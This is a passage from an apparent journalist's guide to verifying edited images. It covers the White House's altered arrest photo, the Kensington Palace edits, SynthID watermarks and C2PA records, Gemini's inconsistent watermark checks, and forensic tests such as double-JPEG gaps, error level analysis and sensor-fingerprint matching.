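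Other evidence makes it implausible that Noem's staff removed tears from a genuine picture, which would produce the same overlay. A lawyer for Levy Armstrong who was at the arrest told The Intercept that she had not cried. She also does not appear to cry in her husband's video of more than seven minutes, which Brook and Raza (2026) describe in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*. Thompson asked the White House whether it had altered the photograph, and why. Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, answered with a post that included the line "The memes will continue." He neither denied nor explained the alteration.

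The tool remains unknown. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, describes two tests by the *New York Times*. In one, the commercial detector Resemble.AI rated Noem's picture real and found signs of manipulation in the White House version. In the other, the newspaper asked two AI systems, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to alter Noem's photograph and got nearly identical crying pictures. The second test shows how easily someone could have made the edit with AI, but it does not identify the tool, since two different systems gave much the same picture.

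### The Kensington Palace photographs

On 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain, Kensington Palace, the office of the Prince and Princess of Wales, issued a photograph of the princess, Catherine, with her three children. The palace published only one version. It was her first official picture since abdominal surgery in January, and rumours about her health were already circulating.

The Associated Press (AP), Getty, Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) withdrew the Princess of Wales photograph by the evening of its release because they had seen a fault in the scene. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024), an AP report, describes a mismatch between Princess Charlotte's left hand and the sleeve of her sweater. AP told clients that the source appeared to have manipulated the image and that no replacement would follow. It did not suggest that the whole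 picture was fake. AP's standards allow minor cropping and toning but not altered content, so it could withdraw the photograph without knowing how much of it had changed.

Britain's PA news agency asked the palace for clarification, received none, and withdrew the picture on Monday. Shortly afterwards, a message signed by Catherine said she did "occasionally experiment with editing" and apologised for any confusion. A palace official told the *New York Times* that she had made minor adjustments. As Melley and Lawless (2024) report in *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo*, the palace said it would not release the unedited photograph.

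ABC News obtained the file the palace sent out and read its metadata. *Kate Middleton photo controversy* (Kindelan, 2024) lists a Canon 5D Mark IV camera with a 50 mm lens, and processing in Adobe Photoshop at 9:54 p.m. on 8 March and again at 9:39 a.m. on 9 March. These entries agree with the admission but do not show which pixels changed.

Without a reference version, experts could only suggest explanations that fit the visible faults. Farid thought the most likely explanations were a clumsy repair, such as removing a stain from the sweater, or a camera feature that merges several exposures so that everyone smiles. Cole Whitecotton of the National Center for Media Forensics in Denver told Putterman that the picture looked like a composite, possibly of several photographs. They agreed that the edits were minor or not malicious, and none of the experts in Putterman's report thought AI had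 generated the whole picture. They could not tell whether all the faces came from the same moment, which the unedited frames would have shown.

Within days, the same problem turned up in a second palace picture, issued in April 2023, of Queen Elizabeth II with ten young relatives. Reuters' photo editors found eight places where someone had clearly cloned parts of the image, according to *Second British royal photo involving Kate digitally altered* (2024). CNN (2024) found signs of alteration in as many as 19 places, including mismatched lighting and a blurred shoulder. The counts probably differ partly because Reuters reported only clear cloning, but neither organization had an unedited frame to check its list against. Reuters, Getty and other agencies had also missed the edits when the palace first issued the picture, so a long publication history doesn't prove that a photograph is intact.

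### Invisible watermarks

Some AI tools put a visible logo on their output. In March 2026 PolitiFact found the Gemini logo in the bottom right corner of some false pictures of US soldiers supposedly captured by Iran. A forger can crop out a logo, so Google also embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in the pixels of images that its tools generate or edit. Kohli and Richardson (2025) report in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that more than 20 billion items, including other media, have been watermarked since 2023.

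A much simpler scheme shows how software can detect a mark that people can't see. A program adds 1 to the brightness of some pixels and subtracts 1 from the others, following a secret pattern. The checker takes each pixel's deviation from its surroundings, multiplies it by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and adds up the results. Positive and negative results mostly cancel in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one each pixel contributes an extra 1 on average.

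If the deviations typically vary by about 10 and are independent, a marked area of 10,000 pixels gives a total near 10,000, while chance alone gives totals of around ±1,000. An area of 400 pixels gives about 400, while chance gives around ±200, which is too close for a reliable answer. SynthID uses neural networks that Google trained together, one to embed the mark and one to find it, but the size of the edited area still matters. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists "Likely too small an edit" among the reasons for an unclear result.

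A positive result, if the checker has read the mark correctly, is strong evidence that the picture went through that company's tools. Google says a positive result means that its AI created or edited all or part of the picture. It does not show which part, so an otherwise genuine photograph with one changed face can produce the same result as an invented scene. OpenAI says a detected signal does not show who made the content or why, or whether its context is right. A hostile user could also make a trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool so that the mark makes it look invented. Searching for the earlier version guards against this too.

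A negative result has many possible causes. The editor may have used a tool that doesn't add a watermark, such as Photoshop's ordinary brushes. The picture may predate the watermarking scheme. Compression, cropping, noise or further editing may have degraded the mark. Google tells users on its help page that an undetected mark means Google AI did not create or edit the image, but it also concedes there that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI's position is sounder because it draws no conclusion when its checker finds nothing.

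On 19 May 2026 OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It also opened a public checker. Although both companies use SynthID, each company's checker detects only its own marks.

| | Gemini | OpenAI's checker |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID marks it reads | Google's | OpenAI's |
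| Signed records it reads (explained below) | Version 2.2 or later, from products on an approved list | OpenAI's own |
| File types | Images, video, audio | Images, audio, PDF |
| Form | Question to a chatbot | Upload page, or a programming interface |

A news desk should run a suspect image through both Gemini and OpenAI's checker, because either can miss an AI-generated image. In a small trial for eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), Gemini recognised a cropped image made with Google's AI but not one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's checker recognised a ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it.

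A false picture of Senator McConnell on life support, which spread on X and Reddit in July 2026, shows how easily people confuse the company that developed a watermark with the company whose tool made the picture. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Snopes found the watermark and that it had survived screenshots across platforms. The headline credits Google, which developed the technology. But *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) traces the picture to OpenAI's tools, using OpenAI's checker. Payne also found tangled tubes and distorted monitors in the picture, and no credible news reports of the scene. The watermark survived screenshots in this case but not in eWeek's, so a screenshot may or may not remove it. Snopes now uses SynthID in nearly all its articles on fake images but advises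 against relying on it alone.

### Contradictory answers from Gemini

The Levy Armstrong picture exposed a different weakness, in how Gemini reports its result. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three attempts on 22 January 2026.

In the first test, reporters uploaded three files: the White House picture, a cropped and re-saved copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini answered that SynthID indicated Google AI in the first two and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published an article based on this answer. Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce the result. When they asked again, Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph", without mentioning SynthID, and described the woman in it as looking stoic. Less than an hour later, Gemini gave a third answer, citing SynthID and ruling out Google AI.

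Google asked for the files and the exact wording of the question, which the reporters had not kept. It never explained the discrepancy. On 24 January The Intercept changed its article and headline. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the first answer wrongly reported a mark or the third missed one, because the public has no independent way to read Google's marks.

The second answer is the easiest to discount. According to Kohli and Richardson, Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning". If an answer does not mention SynthID, the user cannot tell whether the check took place and may be reading only the chatbot's opinion. The word "stoic" fits Noem's version and not the crying one, so Gemini may have confused the files, but no one has established this.

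Lead Stories demonstrated such a confusion six months later. For *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk made one image and one video with Google AI and took one real photograph and one real clip. In two chats he uploaded a real item and then an AI one, and in two others he reversed the order, asking each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the same result as the first, so two of the second answers were false positives and two were false negatives. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it occurred even when the first file was an image and the second a video.

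On 16 July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. Schenk does not link the fault to the Levy Armstrong case. The Intercept first asked about three files at once and got different answers for them, so this fault alone would not explain that result.

Both episodes show why it helps to start a new chat for each file, ask about that file only, and check that the answer mentions SynthID. Repeating the question is also useful, as is saving the file, the exact question and every answer. It also helps to test Gemini the same day on one image known to carry Google's mark and one known photograph. If it gets either wrong, its answer about the suspect picture can't be relied on.

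### Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record describes a file's history and is signed so that changes to it can be detected. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies publicly call the records Content Credentials. Unlike a watermark, a record can list the device, the time and the edits.

A camera or program makes a signed C2PA record in three steps. It computes a hash, a short code like the checksum in the previous section, from the image data. It puts the hash in a record with statements such as "captured with this camera" or "edited with this program". Then it signs the record with a secret key. An editing program that supports C2PA can add another signed record that refers to the previous one, building up a history.

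To check the record, a program recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then verifies the signature with the signer's public key and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted companies. Changing one protected pixel changes the hash, so the check fails. A forger would need a trusted signer's secret key to produce a valid replacement.

A valid record proves that the holder of that key signed this data with these statements, and that nobody has changed the signed data since. It can't show that a caption is true. Its value as evidence about the scene depends on the signer. A record from a camera maker supports the claim that the picture came from a camera, but a camera can also photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional.

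An invalid record does not prove deception. Google's help page lists harmless causes, such as a bug in the app that wrote the record or software that Gemini does not support. Editing the image in an ordinary program that doesn't update the record also causes an error, whether the edit is a crop or a face swap.

A missing record means even less, because the uploads and screenshots that strip other metadata can remove a record too. This is why OpenAI pairs records with SynthID watermarks. The two checks can also give different results for the same file. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a sample result with a trusted C2PA record from OpenAI but no detected watermark, and in that case the valid record is enough to establish the origin.

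### Signing in cameras and newsrooms

More cameras now sign pictures at capture, but few of the pictures that reach news desks are signed this way. Sony's system covers JPEG and raw stills but, as of December 2026, not video. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that individual photographers can now buy a licence to share the proof. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro, which signs photo data at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the feature, which he and his colleagues at WITNESS had sought for more than a decade, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Older phones and cameras will stay in use for years, so a missing signature is no reason to suspect an eyewitness's picture.

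*The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, expected in January 2026 that wide adoption of C2PA would take at least another year. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese report on AI disinformation in Ukraine and its public broadcaster, finds that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its role for newsrooms is shifting to proving that real footage is real. Another problem is that Japanese broadcasters cannot carry C2PA records in their broadcast signal.

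Records can also endanger sources. In an August 2026 article on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick relays a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that writes C2PA records, and later wants to pass footage anonymously to investigative reporters. The record could reveal who she is, even though she used no AI. A news desk that receives a signed file from a confidential source should read the record before forwarding or publishing the file, and keep the signed copy private.

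## Test compression history and sensor noise

If the searches find no earlier version or watermark, the examiner has to look for a splice in the suspect copy itself. The classical tests check whether one area of the picture went through the same processing as the rest. Compression is a sensible place to start, because JPEG saving is the last step between lens and file and weakens the traces of every earlier step.

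### Gaps left by two JPEG saves

When someone opens a camera's JPEG, pastes in a figure and saves the result as a JPEG, the background has been compressed twice. Suppose that at one frequency the camera's rounding step is 5 and the editing program's is 3. The camera turned every background coefficient into a multiple of 5. The second save divides those multiples by 3 and rounds, so 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The background never produces 1, 4, 6 or 9. The pasted figure's coefficients were not multiples of 5 before the last save, so they produce those missing values.

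These steps are realistic because, with the standard JPEG tables, saving at quality 85 and then at 90 gives steps of 5 and 3 wherever the table's base value is 16.

Reversing the order, with a step of 3 and then 5, removes the gaps. The table shows how many whole-number coefficients end up at each stored value.

| Stored value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
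| Step 5, then 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Step 3 only (pasted figure) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Step 3, then 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Step 5 only (pasted figure) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, give the general formula. For a first step Q₁ and a second step Q₂, the count at stored value q is:

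n(q) = Q₁ × (⌊(Q₂/Q₁)(q + ½)⌋ − ⌈(Q₂/Q₁)(q − ½)⌉ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down and ⌈ ⌉ round up. The formula counts the multiples of Q₁ that the second save rounds to q. If the first save uses a step of 5 and the second a step of 3, the value 1 covers the range from 1.5 to 4.5, which contains no multiple of 5, so it is left empty. If the steps are 3 and then 5, each range is 5 wide and always contains at least one multiple of 3, so no value is left empty. The pattern repeats every Q₁ divided by the greatest common divisor of the two steps, which is every 5 values in the first example and every 3 in the second.

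A pasted figure usually looks as if it had been saved only once, even if it came from a JPEG. Its old grid of 8 by 8 blocks can sit in 64 positions relative to the new one, and in 63 of them the new blocks cut across the old ones and mix their coefficients. Blocks on the figure's outline contain both pasted and original pixels, so they follow neither the single-save nor the double-save pattern.

A detector can use the counts to judge each block. An occupied value collects 5 original coefficients after both saves but only 3 after a single save, so it is 5/3 times as probable in the background as in the figure. If a block has ten nonzero coefficients at frequencies with these steps, and all ten lie on occupied values, those values are (5/3)¹⁰, or about 165, times as probable if the block belongs to the background as if it belongs to the figure. One coefficient of 4 is strong evidence that the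 block belongs to the figure, but not proof, because programs round again when they convert coefficients to pixels, which pushes some background coefficients into the gaps.

Korus (2018), in *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes*, tested eight families of detectors on 4,620 forgeries made from 220 realistic edits. He inserted each altered area into a JPEG of quality 80 to 100 and saved the result at the same or a higher quality. Three detectors based on gaps and uneven counts reached F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.59 at their best thresholds. Detectors that examined the first digits of the coefficients in windows of 32 to 64 pixels reached about 0.7, but they produced more false positives and took over a minute per picture, compared with half a second for the best gap detector.

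All of these scores come from the easier case, in which the last save was at higher quality than the first. Even so, detectors that judge small areas struggled when the two qualities were close together or when the first save was at quality 96 or above. When the first save was above 99, detection failed even with the largest windows. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) adds that a last save at lower quality easily hides the statistics that reveal double compression.

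Platforms usually save the image again at a coarser setting. At quality 75 the step at the example frequency is 8, so the background's coefficients of 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30 become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Neither the background nor the figure has missing values any more.

Pictures saved at quality 100 need a different test, because all the quantization steps are 1 and leave no gaps. Böhme and Kirchner describe one that saves the picture again and counts the blocks whose pixels do not change. Blocks stop changing after a few saves, but an area edited between two saves takes longer to do so than its surroundings. Flat blocks stop changing at once, whatever their history. The test also depends on which JPEG software saved the picture.

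*Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) describes a stricter test, which searches for an input that could have produced each block's exact pixels through an assumed series of JPEG saves. If no such input exists, something else changed the block. The test needs no statistics, but its result is valid only if the assumed series is correct.

Examiners can easily misread gaps that run through the entire picture. These gaps show that somebody saved the file twice, which happens whenever a photographer crops a picture or an agency exports it. A splice is a possible explanation only where one area lacks the gaps found around it, and even there the cause may be a caption or a blurred number plate added after the first save. Flat sky also needs caution, because most of its coefficients are zero and give the detector almost no information.

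### JPEG ghosts and misaligned grids

A pasted area can also carry its own compression history. Suppose it comes from a web picture heavily compressed with a step of 10, and the editor saves the composite with a step of 3. Coefficients of 10, 20 and 30 become 9, 21 and 30. The examiner re-saves the suspect picture with a series of steps and adds up the squared changes in these coefficients each time. The total is 14 for a step of 8, 2 for a step of 10 and 14 for a step of 11. Of these steps, the area changes least at 10, the step used in its earlier compression.

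On a map of the differences at that quality, the area appears as a dark patch, known as a JPEG ghost. The patch is visible only if the new blocks line up with the old ones, so the examiner repeats the series with the picture shifted to each of the 64 grid positions. Smooth walls and skies also look dark, but they do so at every quality, while a ghost appears around one quality and then fades. The test works only if the pasted area was compressed more strongly than the composite was afterwards.

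Grid tests look for the seams between blocks instead. In an authentic JPEG, the seams form one grid across the frame, but a pasted area can introduce a second grid. ZERO, a 2019 detector, uses the fact that compression sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It divides the picture into blocks at each of the 64 possible grid positions and counts the zeros. The correct position gives the most zeros, so an area where a different position gives the most has its own grid.

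Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, tested ZERO and fourteen other tools on forgeries with no visible change. They made each forgery by processing one raw photograph twice, with a single setting changed, and combining the two results. The scene itself was unaltered, so a tool could succeed only by detecting the changed trace. They scored the tools from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. When only the JPEG grid differed, ZERO scored 0.80 and the best coefficient test scored 0.49. When only the noise or the colour mosaic differed, ZERO scored 0.00 because it marked nothing, which is correct for a test that has found no evidence.

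These forgeries were not saved again after the two halves were combined, so the scores are a best case for a news desk. Two older grid detectors scored only 0.18 and 0.24 in Korus's trial, but the inserted areas in that trial came from uncompressed pictures, so they had no second grid to detect.

A separate grid can also have an innocent cause. If a broadcaster places a photograph inside a graphic, or a user posts a collage, each picture keeps its own grid. Two grids across the whole frame suggest a crop rather than a splice.

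### Error level analysis

Error level analysis, or ELA, is simpler than a ghost test. A program saves the suspect picture as a JPEG at one chosen quality, often 90 or 95, subtracts the result from the suspect picture and brightens the difference to make it visible. An area with a different compression history should change by a different amount and stand out.

Saving a picture a second time at identical settings changes very little. A coefficient that is already a multiple of 3, for example, stays the same when a program rounds it to a multiple of 3 again. *Scientific Image Tampering Detection Based On Noise Inconsistencies* (2020) repeats the common claim that a picture saved twice at quality 90 equals one saved once at quality 81, which is wrong because quality settings are not percentages.

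How much an area changes depends heavily on what it shows. If a picture was saved at quality 75 and the ELA save uses quality 90, the steps for the finest horizontal ripples are 31 and 12. A block of smooth sky has a coefficient of 0 there, which the ELA save leaves unchanged. A block with a sharp edge may have a coefficient of 31, which the ELA save turns into 36. The edge therefore looks bright in the ELA image and the sky looks black, even if neither was edited. Lettering, hair, foliage and patterned clothes look bright for the same reason.

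Only comparisons between similar things are fair, such as two sharp edges or two areas of the same fabric. It is normal for a face to appear bright on the map and a wall dark. A clear difference between two similar signs in equally sharp focus is worth a closer look, but the map does not show its cause.

In *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis*, Mandala (2026) used CASIA v2.0, a public collection of 12,614 authentic and altered pictures, to measure how much information ELA contains. In this collection, 60% of the altered pictures are TIFF files and none of the authentic ones are, so labeling every TIFF as altered reaches an AUC of 0.80 without examining any pixels. Mandala therefore based his main comparison on the 9,501 JPEG files.

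On those files, a classifier trained on ELA statistics from a single quality setting reached an AUC of 0.81. Using seven settings from 30 to 95, an approach close to the ghost method, raised the AUC to 0.99. These scores come from trained software that weighs dozens of measurements, so they don't show how well a person can judge an ELA map by eye.

The high score also depends on CASIA. Mandala's full system, which adds other measurements to ELA, scored 0.71 without retraining on Columbia, a set of small spliced blocks. It scored 0.50, which is chance, on copy-move forgeries from another collection, because a patch copied within one picture has the same compression history as its surroundings. But it scored 0.99 on CASIA's own copy-move pictures, probably because making these forgeries added a round of saving or other processing that the authentic pictures never went through. If so, the system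 is partly detecting that someone re-saved a file, which picture editors do every day.

Re-saving also removes much of the evidence. When Mandala converted the whole collection to JPEG at quality 85 or 75 before testing, the AUC fell to about 0.84. He recommends the method for screening, not as the sole basis for judging authenticity. Ordinary single-quality ELA calls for even more caution, and a news desk should not publish an ELA map as proof of manipulation.

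### Colour-mosaic and local-noise tests

Colour-mosaic tests look for the repeating pattern left at an earlier stage, when the camera fills in missing colour values. A program predicts each value from its neighbours, for example as the average of the four around it. The error is close to zero where the camera computed the value in much the same way, and larger where the sensor measured it. The errors form a regular checkerboard, and an area where this pattern is missing or shifted is suspicious.

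Because the mosaic repeats every two pixels in each direction, a pasted area has a three in four chance of being out of step with its surroundings. In the trial by Bammey and colleagues, the best mosaic detector scored 0.68 when only the position of the mosaic differed. It scored 0.13 on forgeries that combined several changed traces, usually including JPEG compression. JPEG removes the finest detail in a picture, including patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. The test is therefore useful for little besides raw files, uncompressed pictures and very lightly compressed ones.

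A camera's own processing can also break or imitate the pattern. Digital zoom computes new pixels from old ones, and Böhme and Kirchner note that doubling a picture's size leaves periodic traces much like those of the mosaic. A phone recomputes pixels when it blurs a background or merges several exposures, so the checkerboard can vary within an unedited photograph.

Noise tests divide a picture into tiles, estimate the random variation in each and mark the tiles that differ. A face from a grainy night photograph should stand out in a clean daylight scene. But noise also varies with brightness within a single exposure. In the raw data, the variance is approximately A + B × u, where u is the brightness and A and B depend on the camera and its settings. With A = 1 and B = 2, a shadow at brightness 25 has a variance of 51 and a wall at brightness 100 has a variance of 201, so the noise on the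 wall is about twice as strong in standard deviation. The camera then adjusts the colours and brightens dark tones, which changes the relationship again.

The three noise detectors in the same trial scored between 0.01 and 0.10, even on forgeries that differed only in noise. Scores varied widely from picture to picture, so a noise map sometimes marks the right area. Many tools also marked areas by mistake when they could not detect the trace, and Bammey and colleagues conclude that only trained people can use them. An examiner should not rely on the map unless they can say which feature of the scene would produce the marked shape in an authentic picture.

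### Matching the sensor fingerprint

The sensor fingerprint, or PRNU, can provide stronger evidence because the examiner knows what pattern to expect at each pixel. The test requires a set of other pictures from the same camera as a reference, but not an earlier version of the suspect picture.

If K is the fingerprint at one pixel, X the light from the scene and Θ all other noise, the recorded value is Y = (1 + K) × X + Θ. An element that reads one per cent high has K = 0.01. To isolate this small signal, a program smooths each reference picture with a denoising filter and subtracts the smoothed version from the picture. What remains is the noise residual, W. The program then combines the residuals from all the reference pictures:

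K̂ = (W₁Y₁ + W₂Y₂ + …) / (Y₁² + Y₂² + …)

Multiplying by Y gives bright pictures more weight, because the fingerprint is stronger there. Suppose the element with K = 0.01 has a residual of 2.6 in a picture where its brightness is 200, and a residual of 0.1 where it is 50. The formula gives (520 + 5) / (40,000 + 2,500), or about 0.012. A plain average of the two ratios, 0.013 and 0.002, would give 0.0075, which is slightly further from the true value of 0.01.

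Random noise averages out as the number of pictures grows, and recent studies use at least 20 per camera. A news desk that can reach the photographer can ask for 20 or more original files from the same phone, taken with the same lens and at the same resolution, without digital zoom or portrait mode. Pictures of an evenly lit wall or a clear sky work best because they leave no scene detail in the residual. If nobody can supply such pictures, the test is usually impossible.

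To look for a splice, the program divides the suspect picture into blocks and calculates the correlation between each block's residual and the expected pattern, K̂ × Y. Böhme and Kirchner show an example, using blocks of 128 by 128 pixels, in which part of a picture was copied, rotated by 30 degrees and pasted elsewhere. The pasted area stood out because its correlation was close to zero.

The blocks have to be large because the correlations are small even in untouched areas, only a few hundredths in that example. Chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√N in a block of N independent pixels, which is 0.008 for 128 by 128 pixels and 0.03 for 32 by 32. A true correlation of 0.05 is clear in the larger block but hard to tell from chance in the smaller one, so the test may miss a changed licence plate or a small face.

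Correlation can also be low in areas that haven't been altered. Dark areas contain little of the fingerprint, overexposed areas lose it, and strong texture obscures it, so an unaltered black coat can look like a splice. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) describes detectors that account for this by predicting how much correlation each area should have and adjusting the threshold accordingly. *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) applies the same principle, treating tampering as likely where the correlation is lower than expected.

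### Phones that hide or share a fingerprint

Before testing separate blocks, an examiner should check that the whole picture matches the fingerprint. The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE. The program slides the fingerprint across the residual, finds the highest correlation, squares it and divides it by the average squared correlation at other positions. The customary threshold is 60, which corresponds to a peak almost eight times the typical size. According to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, in a test on more than a million pictures from 6,896 cameras, this threshold gave one false match in 100,000 comparisons and detected 97.6% of the true matches.

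That guarantee fails for some newer phones. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, tested over 33,000 Flickr pictures, with 20 to 35 reference pictures per device. Pictures falsely matched the fingerprint of a different phone of the same model in 18.1% of comparisons for the 12-megapixel Galaxy S10, 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro and 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro, though the Huawei figure is based on only two phones. Many other models had rates near zero. Raising the threshold didn't help, because false matches often scored higher than true ones.

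The false matches come from processing that adds the same pattern to pictures from many phones. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found a diagonal pattern in pictures from the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. Most of these pictures matched a fingerprint from any of the other phones. The Galaxy S9 had shown no false matches in the Flickr study, but those pictures came from American S9s, which have a different chip. Pictures from the mid-range A53 to A56, the last of which came out in 2025, have similar patterns.

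Phone processing affects the search for a splice in several ways:

- **Portrait mode on Samsung phones.** The blurred background loses its match with the fingerprint while the person in front keeps it. On the correlation map, an authentic portrait can look like a person pasted into another scene.
- **Portrait mode on iPhones.** The software blurs the background and then adds synthetic noise, so that the blurred area does not look unnaturally clean. The noise pattern is common to many iPhones, which is why portrait mode causes false matches. Leaving the blurred areas out of the comparison greatly reduces them. The sender can also turn off the portrait effect in the Photos app and send the unblurred picture.
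- **High dynamic range (HDR).** The phone merges several exposures and shifts parts of them to line up. In one Samsung picture, the pattern had moved by 5 and 3 pixels in one corner and by 5 and −3 in another. A comparison that expects no shift finds nothing, although the picture is authentic.
- **Shared patterns.** If someone pastes a face from another phone of the same model into the same position in the frame, the shared pattern can match there too, and the map may show no break.

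An examiner who has the Galaxy S phone itself can avoid the diagonal pattern by taking reference pictures as raw files in PRO mode. Using a raw fingerprint from one S10 and a threshold of 60, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found 94% of the true matches and no false ones. The A53 to A56 cannot save raw files, so they cannot provide such a reference.

More recent phones still contain a usable fingerprint, but the standard score often fails to detect it. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 phones from the Google Pixel 10 Pro, Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and iPhone 17 Pro Max lines, using 20 reference pictures per phone. They compared each picture with its own phone and with others of the same model and software version. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of the comparisons with other phones, the standard score identified only 11.2%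 of the true matches for iPhones running iOS 26.1.

They then subtracted each picture's average score with the other phones. Suppose a picture scores 1,500 with the phone that took it, and 1,380, 1,400 and 1,420 with three others. The standard threshold for that group was 1,527, so the standard test misses the match. The difference from the average is 100, well above the new threshold of 59. With this correction, 93.8% of the true matches passed. The gains were smaller elsewhere, from 50.8% to 60.0% for the Pixel 10 Pro and from 30% to 44% for one version of the Galaxy S25 Ultra.

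Loison and colleagues do not consider the method ready for casework. They had at most six phones per group, the method assumes that the right phone is among the candidates, and a 5% rate of false matches is far too high for forensic use. They also tested whole pictures taken without digital zoom, not pasted areas. A block contains far fewer pixels than a whole picture, so its evidence is weaker. If an examiner has a recent phone but no others of the same model, a match at the old threshold of 60 deserves little confidence.

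### Reading the results side by side

| Test | What it needs | What survives recompression | A positive result means | A negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps from double compression | A JPEG whose last save was finer than the one before | Gaps vanish after a coarser save; uneven counts may remain | An area lacks the compression history of its surroundings, through a splice, a caption or local retouching | Little if the last save was coarse, the two qualities were similar or the first was near 100 |
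| JPEG ghost | A pasted area with stronger compression than the final file | Lost if the last save is as coarse as the area's own | An area went through an earlier save that its surroundings did not | The area may come from a high-quality or uncompressed source |
| Block grid | Visible or measurable seams | A mild save may leave the old grid; resizing destroys it | An area has its own grid, as in a splice, a collage or a graphic | The grids may line up, or the pasted area may never have had one |
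| Error level analysis | A JPEG history and similar objects to compare | Differences fade with each save | A reason to run the other tests | Almost nothing |
| Colour mosaic | A raw, uncompressed or very lightly compressed file | Almost nothing | Something recomputed the pixels there, perhaps the phone itself | Little for an ordinary JPEG |
| Local noise | Areas of similar brightness and texture | Noise weakens and becomes uneven | Noise differs there, often because of the scene or the camera | Almost nothing |
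| Sensor fingerprint | At least 20 other pictures from the same camera, and a large enough altered area | Part of it after a mild save at full size; little after shrinking | If the rest of the frame matches, something replaced or heavily processed the area | Large splices are less likely, unless the phone adds a shared pattern or someone photographed a print or a screen |

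## Test for copied areas and retouching

Compression and noise tests often miss copy-move edits because the pasted piece has the same history as the rest of the picture. But copy-move is the one kind of edit whose source is usually still in the file, so an examiner who finds both areas can put them side by side, and readers can check the match without trusting a score.

### Matching blocks and keypoints

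Christlein, Riess and colleagues (2012), in *An Evaluation of Popular Copy-Move Forgery Detection Approaches*, put 15 published methods through one common sequence of steps. Thirteen of them match blocks:

1. Cut the picture into overlapping squares of 16 by 16 pixels, with a new square starting at every pixel. A picture of 3,000 by 2,300 pixels gives about 6.8 million squares.
2. Describe each square by a list of numbers that compression and noise change little. One such description, Zernike moments, has 12 numbers that stay almost the same when the square is rotated.
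3. Find the square with the most similar description to each one.
4. Discard pairs less than 50 pixels apart, because neighbouring parts of a sky or wall look alike anyway.
5. Keep only pairs that share one displacement or, more generally, one combination of shift, rotation and scaling.
6. Report a copy if the remaining pairs cover a large enough connected area.

The other two methods match keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as corners. The software describes the area around each keypoint relative to the keypoint's own size and direction, so a rotated or enlarged copy gets nearly the same description. Keypoint matching is faster because a picture has far fewer keypoints than blocks. With unoptimised code, the keypoint method SIFT took about ten minutes per picture, while the block method Zernike took about two hours. Christlein and colleagues recommend keypoints for screening and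 blocks for close examination.

### Why twenty pairs count and one does not

Suppose a program finds these matches in a picture of 3,000 by 2,300 pixels:

| Position | Matching position | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 900) | (1,640, 860) | (1,240, −40) |
| (431, 917) | (1,671, 877) | (1,240, −40) |
| (402, 958) | (1,642, 918) | (1,240, −40) |
| (2,100, 300) | (620, 1,480) | (−1,480, 1,180) |

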